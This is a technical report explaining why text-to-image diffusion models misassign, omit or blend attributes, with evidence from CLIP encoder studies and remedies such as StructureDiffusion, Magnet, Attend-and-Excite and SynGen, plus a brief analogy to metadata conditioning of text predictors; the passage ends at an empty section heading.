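# Attribute binding failures in text-to-image models and what they show about combining conditions

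## How image models follow a prompt and how combined conditions fail

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or FLUX, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Most prompts contain several conditions that the picture has to match, such as an object, a colour, a material or a style. Models do well on single conditions but worse on combinations, partly because combinations also require attribute binding, which means attaching each attribute to the object it describes.

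An image model can get the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball" wrong through misassignment, omission or blending. In misassignment, an attribute appears on the wrong object, so the model might draw a blue cube and a red ball, or make both shapes red. In omission, an object or attribute is missing, so the model might draw only the red cube, or make the ball grey. In blending, two requested things merge into something intermediate, such as a single purple lump that is flat on some sides and round on the others.

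All of these failures have occurred in real models. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced DALL-E 2, reported that the model had trouble giving two cubes different colours. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for a yellow bowl and a blue cat and got a bowl with no cat. Newer models still make such errors. *TexTailor* (2026) includes a case where Qwen-Image fails on "A blue cloud and a white sky", which may be hard because it reverses the usual colours in photographs of the sky. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) links such failures to combinations that are complex, new or rare in the training data.

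These faults often occur together. In *Predicated Diffusion*, Sueyoshi and Matsubara (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, 400 prompts of the same form as the cube and ball example, and had people inspect the pictures. An attribute had leaked onto the wrong object in 88.5% of them, and an object was missing in 64.8%. These figures add up to 153%, so at least 53% of the pictures had both faults. The inspectors judged only 6% faithful to the prompt. Similar-looking objects, such as a bird and a cat, often blended together.

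### How a diffusion model draws

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random static and remove noise until a picture is left. To train one, engineers add a known amount of noise to a captioned picture and have the network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Training minimizes the squared error of the estimate.

An image model first runs the prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns it into vectors. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and each vector also carries information from other words. Chefer and colleagues explain that in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the vector for "cat" includes information from "blue". The image network needs that information to colour the cat correctly, but the same mixing can also link a colour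 to the wrong noun.

Next the sampler, the program that runs the drawing loop, fills a grid with random numbers. In Stable Diffusion the grid is a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands it at the end. Different starting numbers give a different picture, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore measure binding by success rates over many pictures.

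The network then looks at the noisy grid and the word vectors and estimates the noise. The sampler removes part of it and asks again, 50 times over in the set-up that Chefer and colleagues used. There is a more mathematical way to see what each step does. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write the relation as

$$\epsilon_\theta(z, c) \approx -\sigma \nabla_z \log p(z \mid c)$$

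where $z$ is the noisy picture, $c$ the condition, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's noise estimate. The gradient on the right is the score: the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases its log-probability. The noise estimate is the score with its sign flipped and its size rescaled. Subtracting noise therefore moves the picture towards pictures that are probable given the prompt.

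The early steps matter most for binding. Chefer and colleagues adjusted the picture only during the first 25 of the 50 steps, because the later ones do not change where objects are. If a word has too little influence early on, its object never appears.

Words reach the picture through cross-attention. At this stage the network divides the picture into patches, and each patch weighs all the words in the prompt to decide which to draw on. The network computes a query vector $Q$ for each patch and a key vector $K$ for each word, and turns their match into weights:

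$$A = \text{softmax}\left(QK^T / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and the softmax makes the weights for each patch add up to one. A patch in the middle of the cube might put a weight of 0.5 on "cube", 0.3 on "red" and the rest on other words. The patch then takes in information from the words in those proportions.

Attention doesn't guarantee that every word gets a large weight somewhere, and if "ball" has a low weight in every patch, the picture will have no ball. It also doesn't confine "red" to the patches where "cube" has a high weight. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) attributes the general problem to attention being a soft mixing process over the whole picture, with no rule that keeps one object's features separate from another's. If "cube" and "ball" both have high weights in the same patches, a blend of the two is a plausible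 result. This is only a proposed mechanism, and testing it requires changing the attention weights and checking whether the pictures improve.

Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 put word vectors and picture patches into one sequence and let each attend to all the others, as Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. Information in the older design flows only from text to picture, but in these models the word vectors also change as the picture forms. Baek and colleagues showed this by training a simple classifier on the internal vector for a word such as "car". At the best position in the network, it could detect with 91% accuracy whether the car was missing. These models also tend to use flow matching, where the training input is a straight-line mix of picture and noise and the network predicts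 the difference between the two. The drawing loop stays much the same, and FLUX still drops objects, more often as the prompt names more of them.

The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. During training, engineers occasionally replace the caption with an empty one, so the same network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. At each drawing step the sampler gets both estimates and exaggerates the difference. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in its most readable form:

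$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + s \cdot \left[\epsilon(x_t \mid y) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. With $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary conditional estimate. Suppose that at one point in the grid the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At $s = 7$, the default scale for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.9.

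In theory, guidance favours pictures from which a classifier could easily guess the prompt, though Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's estimates need not correspond to any actual classifier. Stronger guidance also makes the pictures more alike. It does not target binding specifically, because $y$ is the whole prompt and the formula has no term for the link between "red" and "cube". If the conditional estimate already has the colours the wrong way round, a larger $s$ should only make the wrong colours more vivid.

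### One prompt or several runs

In joint conditioning, the model receives the full prompt, such as "a red cube and a blue ball", and has to relate the conditions to one another. In composed conditioning, the sampler instead runs the network separately on "a red cube" and "a blue ball" at every step and combines the outputs. Composable Diffusion, the best-known version, roughly adds the separate updates together.

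Composing keeps "blue" and "cube" in separate prompts, so the text encoder cannot mix them up. But neither run has any information about the other, so the one steering the picture towards a cube and the one steering it towards a ball may well act on the same spot. Results from Sueyoshi and Matsubara fit this explanation, since composing reduced omissions somewhat but produced far more blends. On prompts that named two objects without adjectives, an object was missing outright from 54.7% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 44.5% of Composable Diffusion's. When the inspectors also counted blends as missing objects, the figures rose to 66.0% and 82.3%.

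The distinction between joint and composed conditioning matters most for held-out combinations, where each part was present in training but the combination was not. Joint conditioning gives the network a combination it was not directly trained on. Composed conditioning runs the network separately on each part, all of which were in training, but adding the outputs may not give the combination the user meant.

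### The same question for text

A language model can serve as a text predictor, continuing a given context as its training data would. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask how people could get useful and safe work from a powerful predictor by choosing that context. One of their suggestions is to train on text that carries metadata. In the version they prefer, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, developers insert tags with a document's URL and date at random points in the text. A user could then request an article from a particular reliable site on a particular date, even a future one. The tags would help distinguish a real article from a parody, or from a present-day piece that pretends to come from the future.

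A header applies the same idea with labels placed before the document. With author, date and quality as the labels, one might read:

> author: Charles Darwin | date: 1925 | quality: peer-reviewed

Darwin died in 1882, so no training document carries this header, although each label could be common on its own. Ideally the predictor would apply Darwin's way of arguing to the biology of the 1920s. It might instead omit a condition and produce either ordinary Victorian Darwin, with the date having no effect, or a competent 1925 paper with no distinctive voice. A text that seems to come from about 1900 would be a blend. Misassignment has no clear counterpart here, since all three labels describe the same document and there is no second object to receive the wrong one.

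Most combinations that users want will be less strange than this. For example, a user may want to see what a text with the top quality label would look like from an author who never wrote one.

Text adds a complication that the cube and the ball lack. Hubinger and colleagues treat whatever the user supplies as evidence from which the predictor infers what sort of world would have produced it. In their example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was likely played by brilliant humans, while by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A quality label can thus change what the predictor infers about the author. Given a document labelled "Darwin" and "1925", a predictor might also conclude that someone had mislabelled it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train only on genuine metadata and make this as obvious to the model as they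 can.

### When a combination counts as working

To compare such different cases, this report uses the independence baseline, which is the success rate we would expect if each condition succeeded or failed independently of the others. It equals the product of the individual rates. If a predictor gets author, date and quality right 90% of the time each, the baseline for all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. A predictor that satisfies the full header 73% of the time has therefore lost nothing by combining the labels, even though 73% is lower than 90%.

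Conditions hold if success on the combination is near this baseline, and degrade if it is lower. They collapse if one condition has no effect on the output or if the output blends the conditions.

Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image model, had a large shortfall. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on prompts with one, two and three objects and checked the pictures by hand in *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement*.

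| Objects in the prompt | Observed success | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | – |
| 2 | 49.6% | 95% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 93% |

The one-object rate is based on only 80 prompts, but error in that rate cannot explain the gap. The rate would have to be about 70% to give the two-object result if the two objects were independent. The rates show that the conditions degraded badly when combined. The individual failures count as collapse, because about 93% of the faulty two-object pictures were missing an object and the rest blended the two.

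The baseline for independence should multiply the success rates of conditions requested alone, wherever an experiment provides them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) covers 15 language models given up to a dozen instructions at a time. The fitted success rate is 72% for an instruction given alone. With eight instructions, each succeeds only about 41% of the time, and all eight succeed together 5.7% of the time. Multiplying 72% by itself eight times gives about 7%, so the models look slightly worse than independent. Using 41% instead gives less than 0.1%, which makes the models look far better than independent, but only because the 41% already includes any interference between the instructions.

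Models can also exceed the baseline that assumes conditions are independent. On *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following, the average share of models that solve a task is 33.5% with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. If the constraints were independent, the last two figures would be roughly 11% and 4%. Averaging over strong and weak models accounts for some of the excess. The paper attributes the excess to some tasks being hard for every constraint in them, so that failures cluster in those tasks rather than spreading across all of them. A model can therefore exceed the baseline without being especially good at combining conditions.

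## Attributes mixed in Stable Diffusion's text encoder

Stable Diffusion's developers kept CLIP's text encoder fixed while they trained the image network, so the network had to work with whatever vectors the encoder produced. If the vectors for "a red cube and a blue ball" don't make clear which object is red, an error can arise before denoising begins. Several experiments suggest that this happens, and some partly correct it by changing only the vectors.

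### What CLIP's training rewards

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with text from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the model. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for pictures. Each reduces its input to a single summary vector, and training pulls the summaries of matching pictures and captions together. For a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, let $S_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between picture $j$ and caption $k$. The loss for picture $j$ is

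$$L_j = -\log \frac{e^{S_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A mirror-image loss compares each caption with all the pictures.

Suppose a training batch includes a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, while the other captions describe a dog on a beach, a plate of pasta and so on. A text encoder that recorded only the unordered list "red, cube, blue, ball" would be enough to match the caption to the picture. It would fail only if the batch also contained "a blue cube and a red ball", and captions from the web rarely come in such pairs. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that CLIP's training therefore does little to teach it which adjective goes with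 which noun.

They tested how much the matching task depends on word order by shuffling the nouns and adjectives in captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. In one of their examples, a blue ball behind a green chair becomes a green ball in a blue scene. CLIP's first choice of caption was right for 50.3% of pictures with the original captions and for 42.0% when every caption was shuffled, so it kept more than four-fifths of its accuracy.

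Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested binding directly, with 28,748 choices between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That score may overstate how well CLIP binds attributes, because a model could learn to avoid "the open cat" without using the picture. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes that give no such hint, and it scored between 50% and 58%.

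If the training task causes the weakness, a harder task should reduce it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues continued CLIP's training with scrambled captions added to each batch as wrong answers, and its score on the attribute test rose from 62% to 71%. This fits their explanation, though many errors remain. BLIP, another model trained on pictures and captions, scored 88% without the scrambled captions, so the weakness isn't inherent in learning from captions.

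### How "green" gets into "red"

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's vectors for the individual words as well as the summary. CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, so each word's vector can include information from the words before it but not from those after it. In "a green bag and a red apple", the vector for "bag" cannot contain anything about red, but the vectors for "red" and "apple" can both contain information about green. Colours should therefore leak from earlier objects to later ones.

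In *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Feng, He and colleagues (2022) proposed that the text encoder mixes the attributes of different objects. In one of their examples, Stable Diffusion tends to draw yellow bananas when prompted for "a yellow apple and red bananas". Most bananas are yellow, so this example can't show whether the color leaked from the apple or the model drew bananas in their usual color.

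Their case study of the bag and the apple is better evidence. They first gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a red apple" and got a red apple with the patches of yellowish green that real apples often have. They then ran the encoder on "a green bag and a red apple" and replaced the original vectors with the ones for "a red apple" from this longer prompt. With the same starting noise, the new picture had a large, solid green region that looked unnatural. The original prompt didn't contain the word "green", so the green must have come from the swapped vectors. Feng and colleagues conclude that the vector for "red" was contaminated, but this is only one example, and the vector for "apple" may have carried some of the green too.

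Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, looked for the same mixing across 780 colour prompts. They measured how much each word contributes to another word's vector, and counted the cases where the first object's colour contributes more to the second object's vector than the second object's own colour does. In "a green bench and a red car", for example, "green" would contribute more than "red" to the vector for "car". This happened in about 66% of cases in the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, but in 1.5% in LLaMA 3 8B, a language model trained on text alone. Across all layers, the figures were about 19% for CLIP and 8% for LLaMA.

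Zarei and colleagues also tried to prevent the mixing by adjusting the attention in the encoder's last three layers so that "car" drew less on "green" and more on "red". This improved the automatic score for colours by only about 3%. Earlier layers may already have mixed the attributes by then, but the result also suggests that misdirected attention is only a small part of the problem, and the researchers call it the minor cause.

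### Encoding each phrase separately

Feng and colleagues' remedy, StructureDiffusion, needs no training. For "a green bag and a red apple" it works as follows:

1. A parser finds the noun phrases, "a green bag" and "a red apple".
2. CLIP encodes the full prompt, and then each phrase by itself. The vector for "red" in the separate phrase cannot contain green.
3. The program copies the full prompt's sequence of vectors once for each phrase, and in each copy it overwrites that phrase with the separately encoded version. There are now three sequences: the original, one with a clean bag and one with a clean apple.
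4. In cross-attention, the attention weights $M$ come from the full prompt as usual. The program multiplies them by the value vectors $V_i$ of each sequence, which hold the information that picture patches take in from the words, and averages the results.

With $k$ phrases, the output is

$$O = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(MV_p + MV_1 + \dots + MV_k\right)$$

where $V_p$ comes from the original sequence. The idea is that the weights decide where things go and the values decide what they look like, so the method can clean up the colours without disturbing the layout.

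The effect might be weak because the formula averages three sequences, and only one of them has a clean vector for "red". The other two still contain the version mixed with green, so averaging reduces the contamination by only a third.

StructureDiffusion's measured gains were small. Feng and colleagues asked people to compare its pictures with those from ordinary Stable Diffusion. On descriptions of everyday scenes with at least two colours, people thought StructureDiffusion matched the prompt better in 42.2% of comparisons and worse in 35.6%. On simple prompts of the form "a red apple and a yellow banana", the figures were 31.8% and 27.7%. These figures exclude the 20% of picture pairs that were most alike, so the advantage over all pictures is probably smaller. When people preferred StructureDiffusion on the everyday scenes, they cited better-matched colours as the reason only 14% of the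 time.

On the simple prompts, the share of pictures with both objects in the right colours rose from 19.2% to 22.7%. Part of that gain comes from fewer omissions, since the share with both objects present rose from 34.5% to 38.0%. Among pictures with both objects, the share with the right colours rose from about 56% to about 60%. Zarei and colleagues later found no gain on Stable Diffusion 2, where the automatic colour score went from 0.507 to 0.499.

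### A diffusion model as a classifier

A bad picture does not reveal whether the vectors lacked the binding or the image network failed to use it. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, found a way to test a diffusion model's grasp of a prompt without having it draw. They took an existing picture, added noise, and had the model reconstruct the picture under each of two captions. The model's answer is the caption with the lower reconstruction error, averaged over many amounts of noise:

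$$\tilde{y} = \arg\min_{y} \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is its noisy version, $\tilde{x}_\theta$ is the reconstruction, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The same test can be applied to CLIP by choosing the caption whose summary vector is closer to the picture's.

Clark and Jaini tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Google's Imagen on computer-generated scenes, each containing two objects of different shapes. Each task had 1,000 examples, and the models chose between two descriptions, so guessing would score 50%. Control tasks tested only whether the models could recognise a shape or colour, as in "a sphere" against "a cylinder". Some binding tasks described one object, as in "a yellow sphere" against "a gray sphere" when both colours were in the scene. Others described both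 objects and swapped their attributes, as in "a small sphere and a large cube" against "a large sphere and a small cube".

| Task | CLIP | Stable Diffusion | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| Is this colour present? | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| Colour of a named shape | 53% | 59% | 73% |
| Shape of a named colour | 52% | 65% | 66% |
| Shape and colour, both objects | 54% | 85% | 100% |
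| Shape and size, both objects | 52% | 63% | 99% |
| Colour and size, both objects | 48% | 59% | 86% |
| Shape and position, both objects | 50% | 49% | 74% |

CLIP recognised shapes and colours well but was at chance on every binding task. Stable Diffusion scored 85% on pairs of shapes and colours, even though it uses CLIP's text encoder. This was as high as its score for recognising a single colour. The encoder's vectors must therefore contain some usable information about which colour goes with which shape. Clark and Jaini point out that a diffusion model can relate individual words to parts of the picture through cross-attention, whereas CLIP compares one vector for the whole text with one for the whole image.

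Imagen did better still, perhaps partly because of its text encoder, T5, which Google trained on text alone. Clark and Jaini cite earlier work in which Imagen got worse at colours and positions when it used CLIP's encoder instead. Comparing Imagen with Stable Diffusion isolates the encoder's effect less well, because the two models also differ in size, resolution and training data.

Even CLIP's summary vector contains the binding. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, from the summary of a two-object caption. The classifiers were right at least 99% of the time on combinations they had not seen in training. But classifiers of the same kind reached 85% on a text encoder trained only to list the colours present, so this result is weaker evidence of binding than the 99% suggests. Stronger evidence comes from a second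 experiment, in which they multiplied the text summaries by a single matrix, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, and left CLIP itself unchanged. Accuracy at matching pictures with captions rose from between 50% and 58% to between 94% and 97%. The original summaries therefore contained most of the binding information, but in a form that wasn't aligned with the pictures.

### Repairs to the vectors alone

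Stable Diffusion's image network can draw many combinations of objects and attributes correctly when it gets suitable text vectors. Zarei and colleagues froze the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, for each prompt, adjusted CLIP's text vectors until the network was good at denoising a set of correct pictures. Another model then scored new pictures from 0 to 1 by answering questions about whether they matched the prompt. The colour score rose from 0.36 to 0.75, and the texture score from 0.43 to 0.73. However, because the vectors were fitted to correct pictures, they may contain hints about layout that no encoder could get from the prompt.

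A practical repair has to work on new prompts. Zarei and colleagues trained one linear map that applies to every prompt and recalculates each word's vector from its old vector and those of the two words on either side. This raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score from 0.38 to 0.54, slightly above the 0.52 from retraining the whole text encoder. A simpler map that changes each vector without using its neighbours reached 0.48. It cannot move information between words, so its gain must come from better use of what each vector already held.

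Zarei and colleagues chose their training pictures with the same automatic score they used to measure success, which is one reason for caution. In 1,000 comparisons, however, people preferred the repaired model 51.9% of the time and the original 34.6%.

Much of the remaining trouble may come from the vectors of padding tokens. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so a short prompt is mostly padding. Each padding token still gets a vector, and causal attention lets it take in information from the whole prompt. CLIP's training compares pictures only with the summary vector, which comes from the token that marks the end of the text, so the padding vectors are never checked against pictures.

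In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) tested what the padding does by swapping vectors between prompts such as "blue apple" and "apple". When they replaced only the vector for "apple" with the one from the prompt without a colour, the apple was still blue, though it looked like a painting. When they replaced the end-of-text and padding vectors, they got a realistic apple that was not blue, even though the word "blue" was still in the prompt. For unusual combinations like this, the padding seems to affect the colour more than the words do.

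Padding vectors carry colour unreliably. Zhuang and colleagues found that those further along the sequence gradually lose it, especially when the colour is unusual for the object. With two objects, the padding vectors also mix them. In a prompt about a bird and a car, the words "bird" and "car" drew attention from separate parts of the picture, but the parts that attended to the padding overlapped both. This offers another reason for StructureDiffusion's small gains, since it cleans the word vectors but leaves the full prompt's padding in place.

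Zhuang and colleagues could not untangle the padding directly, so their method, Magnet, strengthens the object words instead. To make a banana bluer, it takes the vector for "banana" in "blue banana" and subtracts the vector for "banana" alone, which leaves roughly the effect of "blue". In practice it averages this difference over five similar objects, because the estimate from the banana itself can be poor. It adds the result to the object's vector and subtracts the corresponding difference for the other object's colour:

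$$\hat{c} = c + \alpha\, v_{\text{own colour}} - \beta\, v_{\text{other colour}}$$

The strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are larger when the padding has lost more of the colour.

People checked ten pictures for each of 240 two-object prompts. The last column below is the product of the other two, which is approximately the share of requested objects that appeared in the right colour.

| Method | Requested objects present | Colour right, if present | Both |
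|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.8% | 59.1% | 39% |
| StructureDiffusion | 64.0% | 63.9% | 41% |
| Magnet | 68.6% | 74.0% | 51% |

Magnet reduced misassignment considerably but omission very little. Attend-and-Excite, which corrects attention during image generation, had nearly the opposite effect. With it, 84.6% of objects appeared, but only 66.2% of those had the right colour. The text vectors therefore seem to contribute more to wrong colours than to missing objects.

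### Later encoders

Developers have since moved away from a single CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 2 uses a larger CLIP, and SDXL uses two CLIP encoders. PixArt-α uses T5, while Stable Diffusion 3 and the first FLUX models combine T5 with CLIP. Zarei and colleagues measured colour scores for all of these models and tried a linear map like the one above on most of them.

| Model | Text encoder | Colour score | With linear map |
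|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | larger CLIP | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| SDXL | two CLIPs | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| FLUX | CLIP and T5 | 0.74 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP and T5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The fault has shrunk a lot, but a better encoder explains only part of the improvement. PixArt-α uses T5 and scores about the same as Stable Diffusion 1.4. DeepFloyd, which also uses T5, scored 0.60, but a version with a smaller image network scored only 0.44. SDXL kept its CLIP encoders and came close to Stable Diffusion 3 when the linear map was added. The map barely improved Stable Diffusion 3, which suggests that its text vectors no longer have a fault that a linear map can fix. The effect may also have been small because some of the map's training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3 itself.

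It is surprising that such a simple map helps the older models at all. The keys and values in cross-attention are already linear functions of the word vectors, so Stable Diffusion's image network could have learned something close to the word-by-word correction in its own weights. Training on a vast number of captioned pictures did not produce this correction, probably because few ordinary captions depend on getting the binding exactly right, which is the explanation Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave for CLIP.

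If a text encoder discards the information about which attribute belongs to which object, no later stage can recover it from the vectors. CLIP seems to have kept most of this information but mixed it up, and Stable Diffusion still often put attributes on the wrong objects, much as if the information had been lost. When an encoder compresses several conditions into vectors that mix them, the next network cannot be relied on to separate them unless its training rewards doing so.

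## Correcting attention during sampling

Cleaner text vectors corrected many colours but brought back few missing objects. Attend-and-Excite, which Chefer and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 1.4, targets the missing objects. It changes the noisy picture during sampling so that every object in the prompt gets strong attention somewhere in the picture, and it leaves the text vectors and the network's weights unchanged.

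### Strengthening the most neglected word

The method needs a list of the object words in the prompt, such as "cube" and "ball". The user can pick them, or a program can extract the nouns. At each step, the method then works as follows:

1. The network runs on the current noisy picture, and the program records the cross-attention weights on a grid of 16 × 16 patches, averaged over layers. Each word now has an attention map: 256 numbers for how strongly each patch draws on that word.
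2. The program ignores the marker that opens every prompt, because Stable Diffusion always gives it a large share of the attention, and rescales the weights of the remaining words.
3. It blurs each object word's map slightly, so that each patch's value also depends on its neighbours.
4. It finds the highest value in each blurred map. The word with the lowest peak is the most neglected, and the loss is one minus that peak.
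5. It shifts the noisy picture in the direction that lowers the loss, and then runs the network again to take the ordinary denoising step.

In symbols, with $\tilde{A}_s(i)$ for the blurred attention of patch $i$ to object word $s$, the loss and the update are

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\left(1 - \max_i \tilde{A}_s(i)\right), \qquad z' = z - \alpha \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

where $z$ is the noisy picture and $\alpha$ is the step size.

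The blur keeps the update from satisfying the loss by driving attention very high on a single patch, which Chefer and colleagues found tends to produce fragments, such as a silhouette with a dog-like head but no dog. With their blur, a lone patch at 0.9 surrounded by patches at 0.1 drops to about 0.6. A patch at 0.7 in the middle of a block at 0.7 stays at 0.7, so the block now has the higher peak.

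Here is one step with invented numbers. Suppose the blurred map for "cube" peaks at 0.7 and the one for "ball" at 0.2. Their losses are 0.3 and 0.8. The overall loss is the larger of the two, so only the ball affects this update. The program then calculates how changing each number in the noisy picture would change the loss. For one number, currently 0.5, the gradient is −0.02, so raising the number would lower the loss. With a step size of 15, its new value is 0.5 − 15 × (−0.02) = 0.8. The other numbers change in the same way, each by its own gradient. When the network runs on the altered picture, "ball" might peak at 0.35. If the peak for "cube" has fallen below that, the next update will work on the cube.

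One update per step may not be enough, so at three points in the first half of sampling the program repeats the update until every object word's peak attention reaches a minimum, or until it has made 20 attempts. The minimum is 0.05 at the start, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. Chefer and colleagues raise it gradually because too many updates at once can push the noisy picture away from anything the network was trained on, which makes the result incoherent.

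The researchers tested Attend-and-Excite on 276 short prompts that paired animals and objects, some with colours, and generated 64 pictures for each. They also asked 65 people to choose which of four methods produced the picture that best matched a prompt. Attend-and-Excite got 91% of the votes for two animals, 78% for an animal with a coloured object and 77% for two coloured objects. Ordinary Stable Diffusion got 2%, 14% and 6%. These votes compare the methods but don't measure how often each one succeeds, since people can prefer a flawed picture to three worse ones.

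A simpler remedy is to multiply the attention to "ball" by a constant. Chefer and colleagues tried this with an existing editing method, Prompt-to-Prompt, and objects often stayed missing. They argue that multiplication strengthens a word only where the picture already responds to it, and the picture doesn't respond anywhere to a missing object. Attend-and-Excite changes the picture itself, so it can create such a place.

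The method increased the time per picture on the same hardware from 5.6 seconds to 9.7, and to about 15.4 when the repeated updates were necessary. Pictures of objects that rarely occur together, such as an elephant and a sombrero, tended to be less realistic and sometimes looked like paintings. The loss has no term for colours, but Chefer and colleagues expected colours to improve anyway, because strengthening an object word should also strengthen the adjective mixed into its vector.

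### Matching each colour to its noun

Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, added the missing information about which colour belongs to which object. Their method, SynGen, uses a grammatical parser to link "red" to "cube" and "blue" to "ball" in the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball". During the first 25 of 50 sampling steps, it then adjusts the noisy image so that the attention maps of linked words overlap and those of unlinked words separate.

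To compare two maps, SynGen rescales each so that its values add up to one, and then measures the distance between them with a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$D(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i A_i \log\frac{A_i}{B_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i B_i \log\frac{B_i}{A_i}$$

The positive part of the loss adds up the distances between each adjective and its noun. The negative part subtracts the average distance between each such pair and every other word in the prompt. Minimising the total pulls "red" towards "cube" and pushes both away from "blue" and "ball".

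Suppose a picture has only two patches, and "cube" has the map (0.9, 0.1) while "ball" has the map (0.1, 0.9), so each object has its own patch. If "red" has the map (0.5, 0.5), its distance from both nouns is 0.44, and the colour could end up on either object. If the update moves "red" to (0.8, 0.2), its distance falls to 0.04 from "cube" and rises to 1.25 from "ball".

Rassin and colleagues asked people to check individual attributes and objects in images generated from three sets of prompts. The first came from the Attend-and-Excite tests and the second from everyday scenes with at least two colours. Rassin and colleagues wrote the third set, with up to three modifiers per object, as in "a blue furry spotted bird".

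| Prompts | Method | Attribute on the right object | Attribute on a wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59% | 69% | 21% |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 82% | 64% | 1% |
| | SynGen | 95% | 24% | 3% |
| Everyday scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 56% | 26% | 33% |
| | SynGen | 64% | 14% | 34% |
| Many modifiers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48% | 30% | 26% |
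| | Attend-and-Excite | 52% | 32% | 11% |
| | SynGen | 75% | 19% | 16% |

An attribute can appear on both the right object and a wrong one in the same picture, so some rows add up to more than 100%. With Attend-and-Excite on the simple pairs, this happened to at least 46% of attributes. Chefer and colleagues were right that a colour tends to appear with its object, but it often spread to the other object as well. SynGen reduced this spreading by almost two-thirds.

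In the everyday scenes, about a third of the objects were missing with all three methods, so the near-zero omission rates on "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" don't carry over to longer descriptions.

People also compared whole pictures, and SynGen came first on all three sets. On the everyday scenes, it won 28% of the comparisons and Attend-and-Excite won 11%, but half had no majority winner, often because no method had produced a good picture. According to the paper's conclusion, SynGen improved on the previous best method by more than 100% on every set, but the improvement was 86% on the set with many modifiers.

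Both parts of the loss seem necessary. When Rassin and colleagues removed the negative part, more objects disappeared, and when they removed the positive part, objects merged, such as a cat and a pillow in one example. People in this test thought the full method matched the prompt best, but they more often preferred the look of ordinary Stable Diffusion. Stronger updates separated the objects better up to a point, then blurred the pictures.

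If SynGen's parser misses the link between "red" and "cube", the method does nothing for that pair, and the picture is much like one from ordinary Stable Diffusion. SynGen's accuracy falls as prompts name more attributes, though less steeply than the other methods' accuracy, and with many modifiers it tends to draw extra objects. SynGen took 9.8 seconds per picture on average, compared with 4 seconds for Stable Diffusion alone.

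### One vector for the whole phrase

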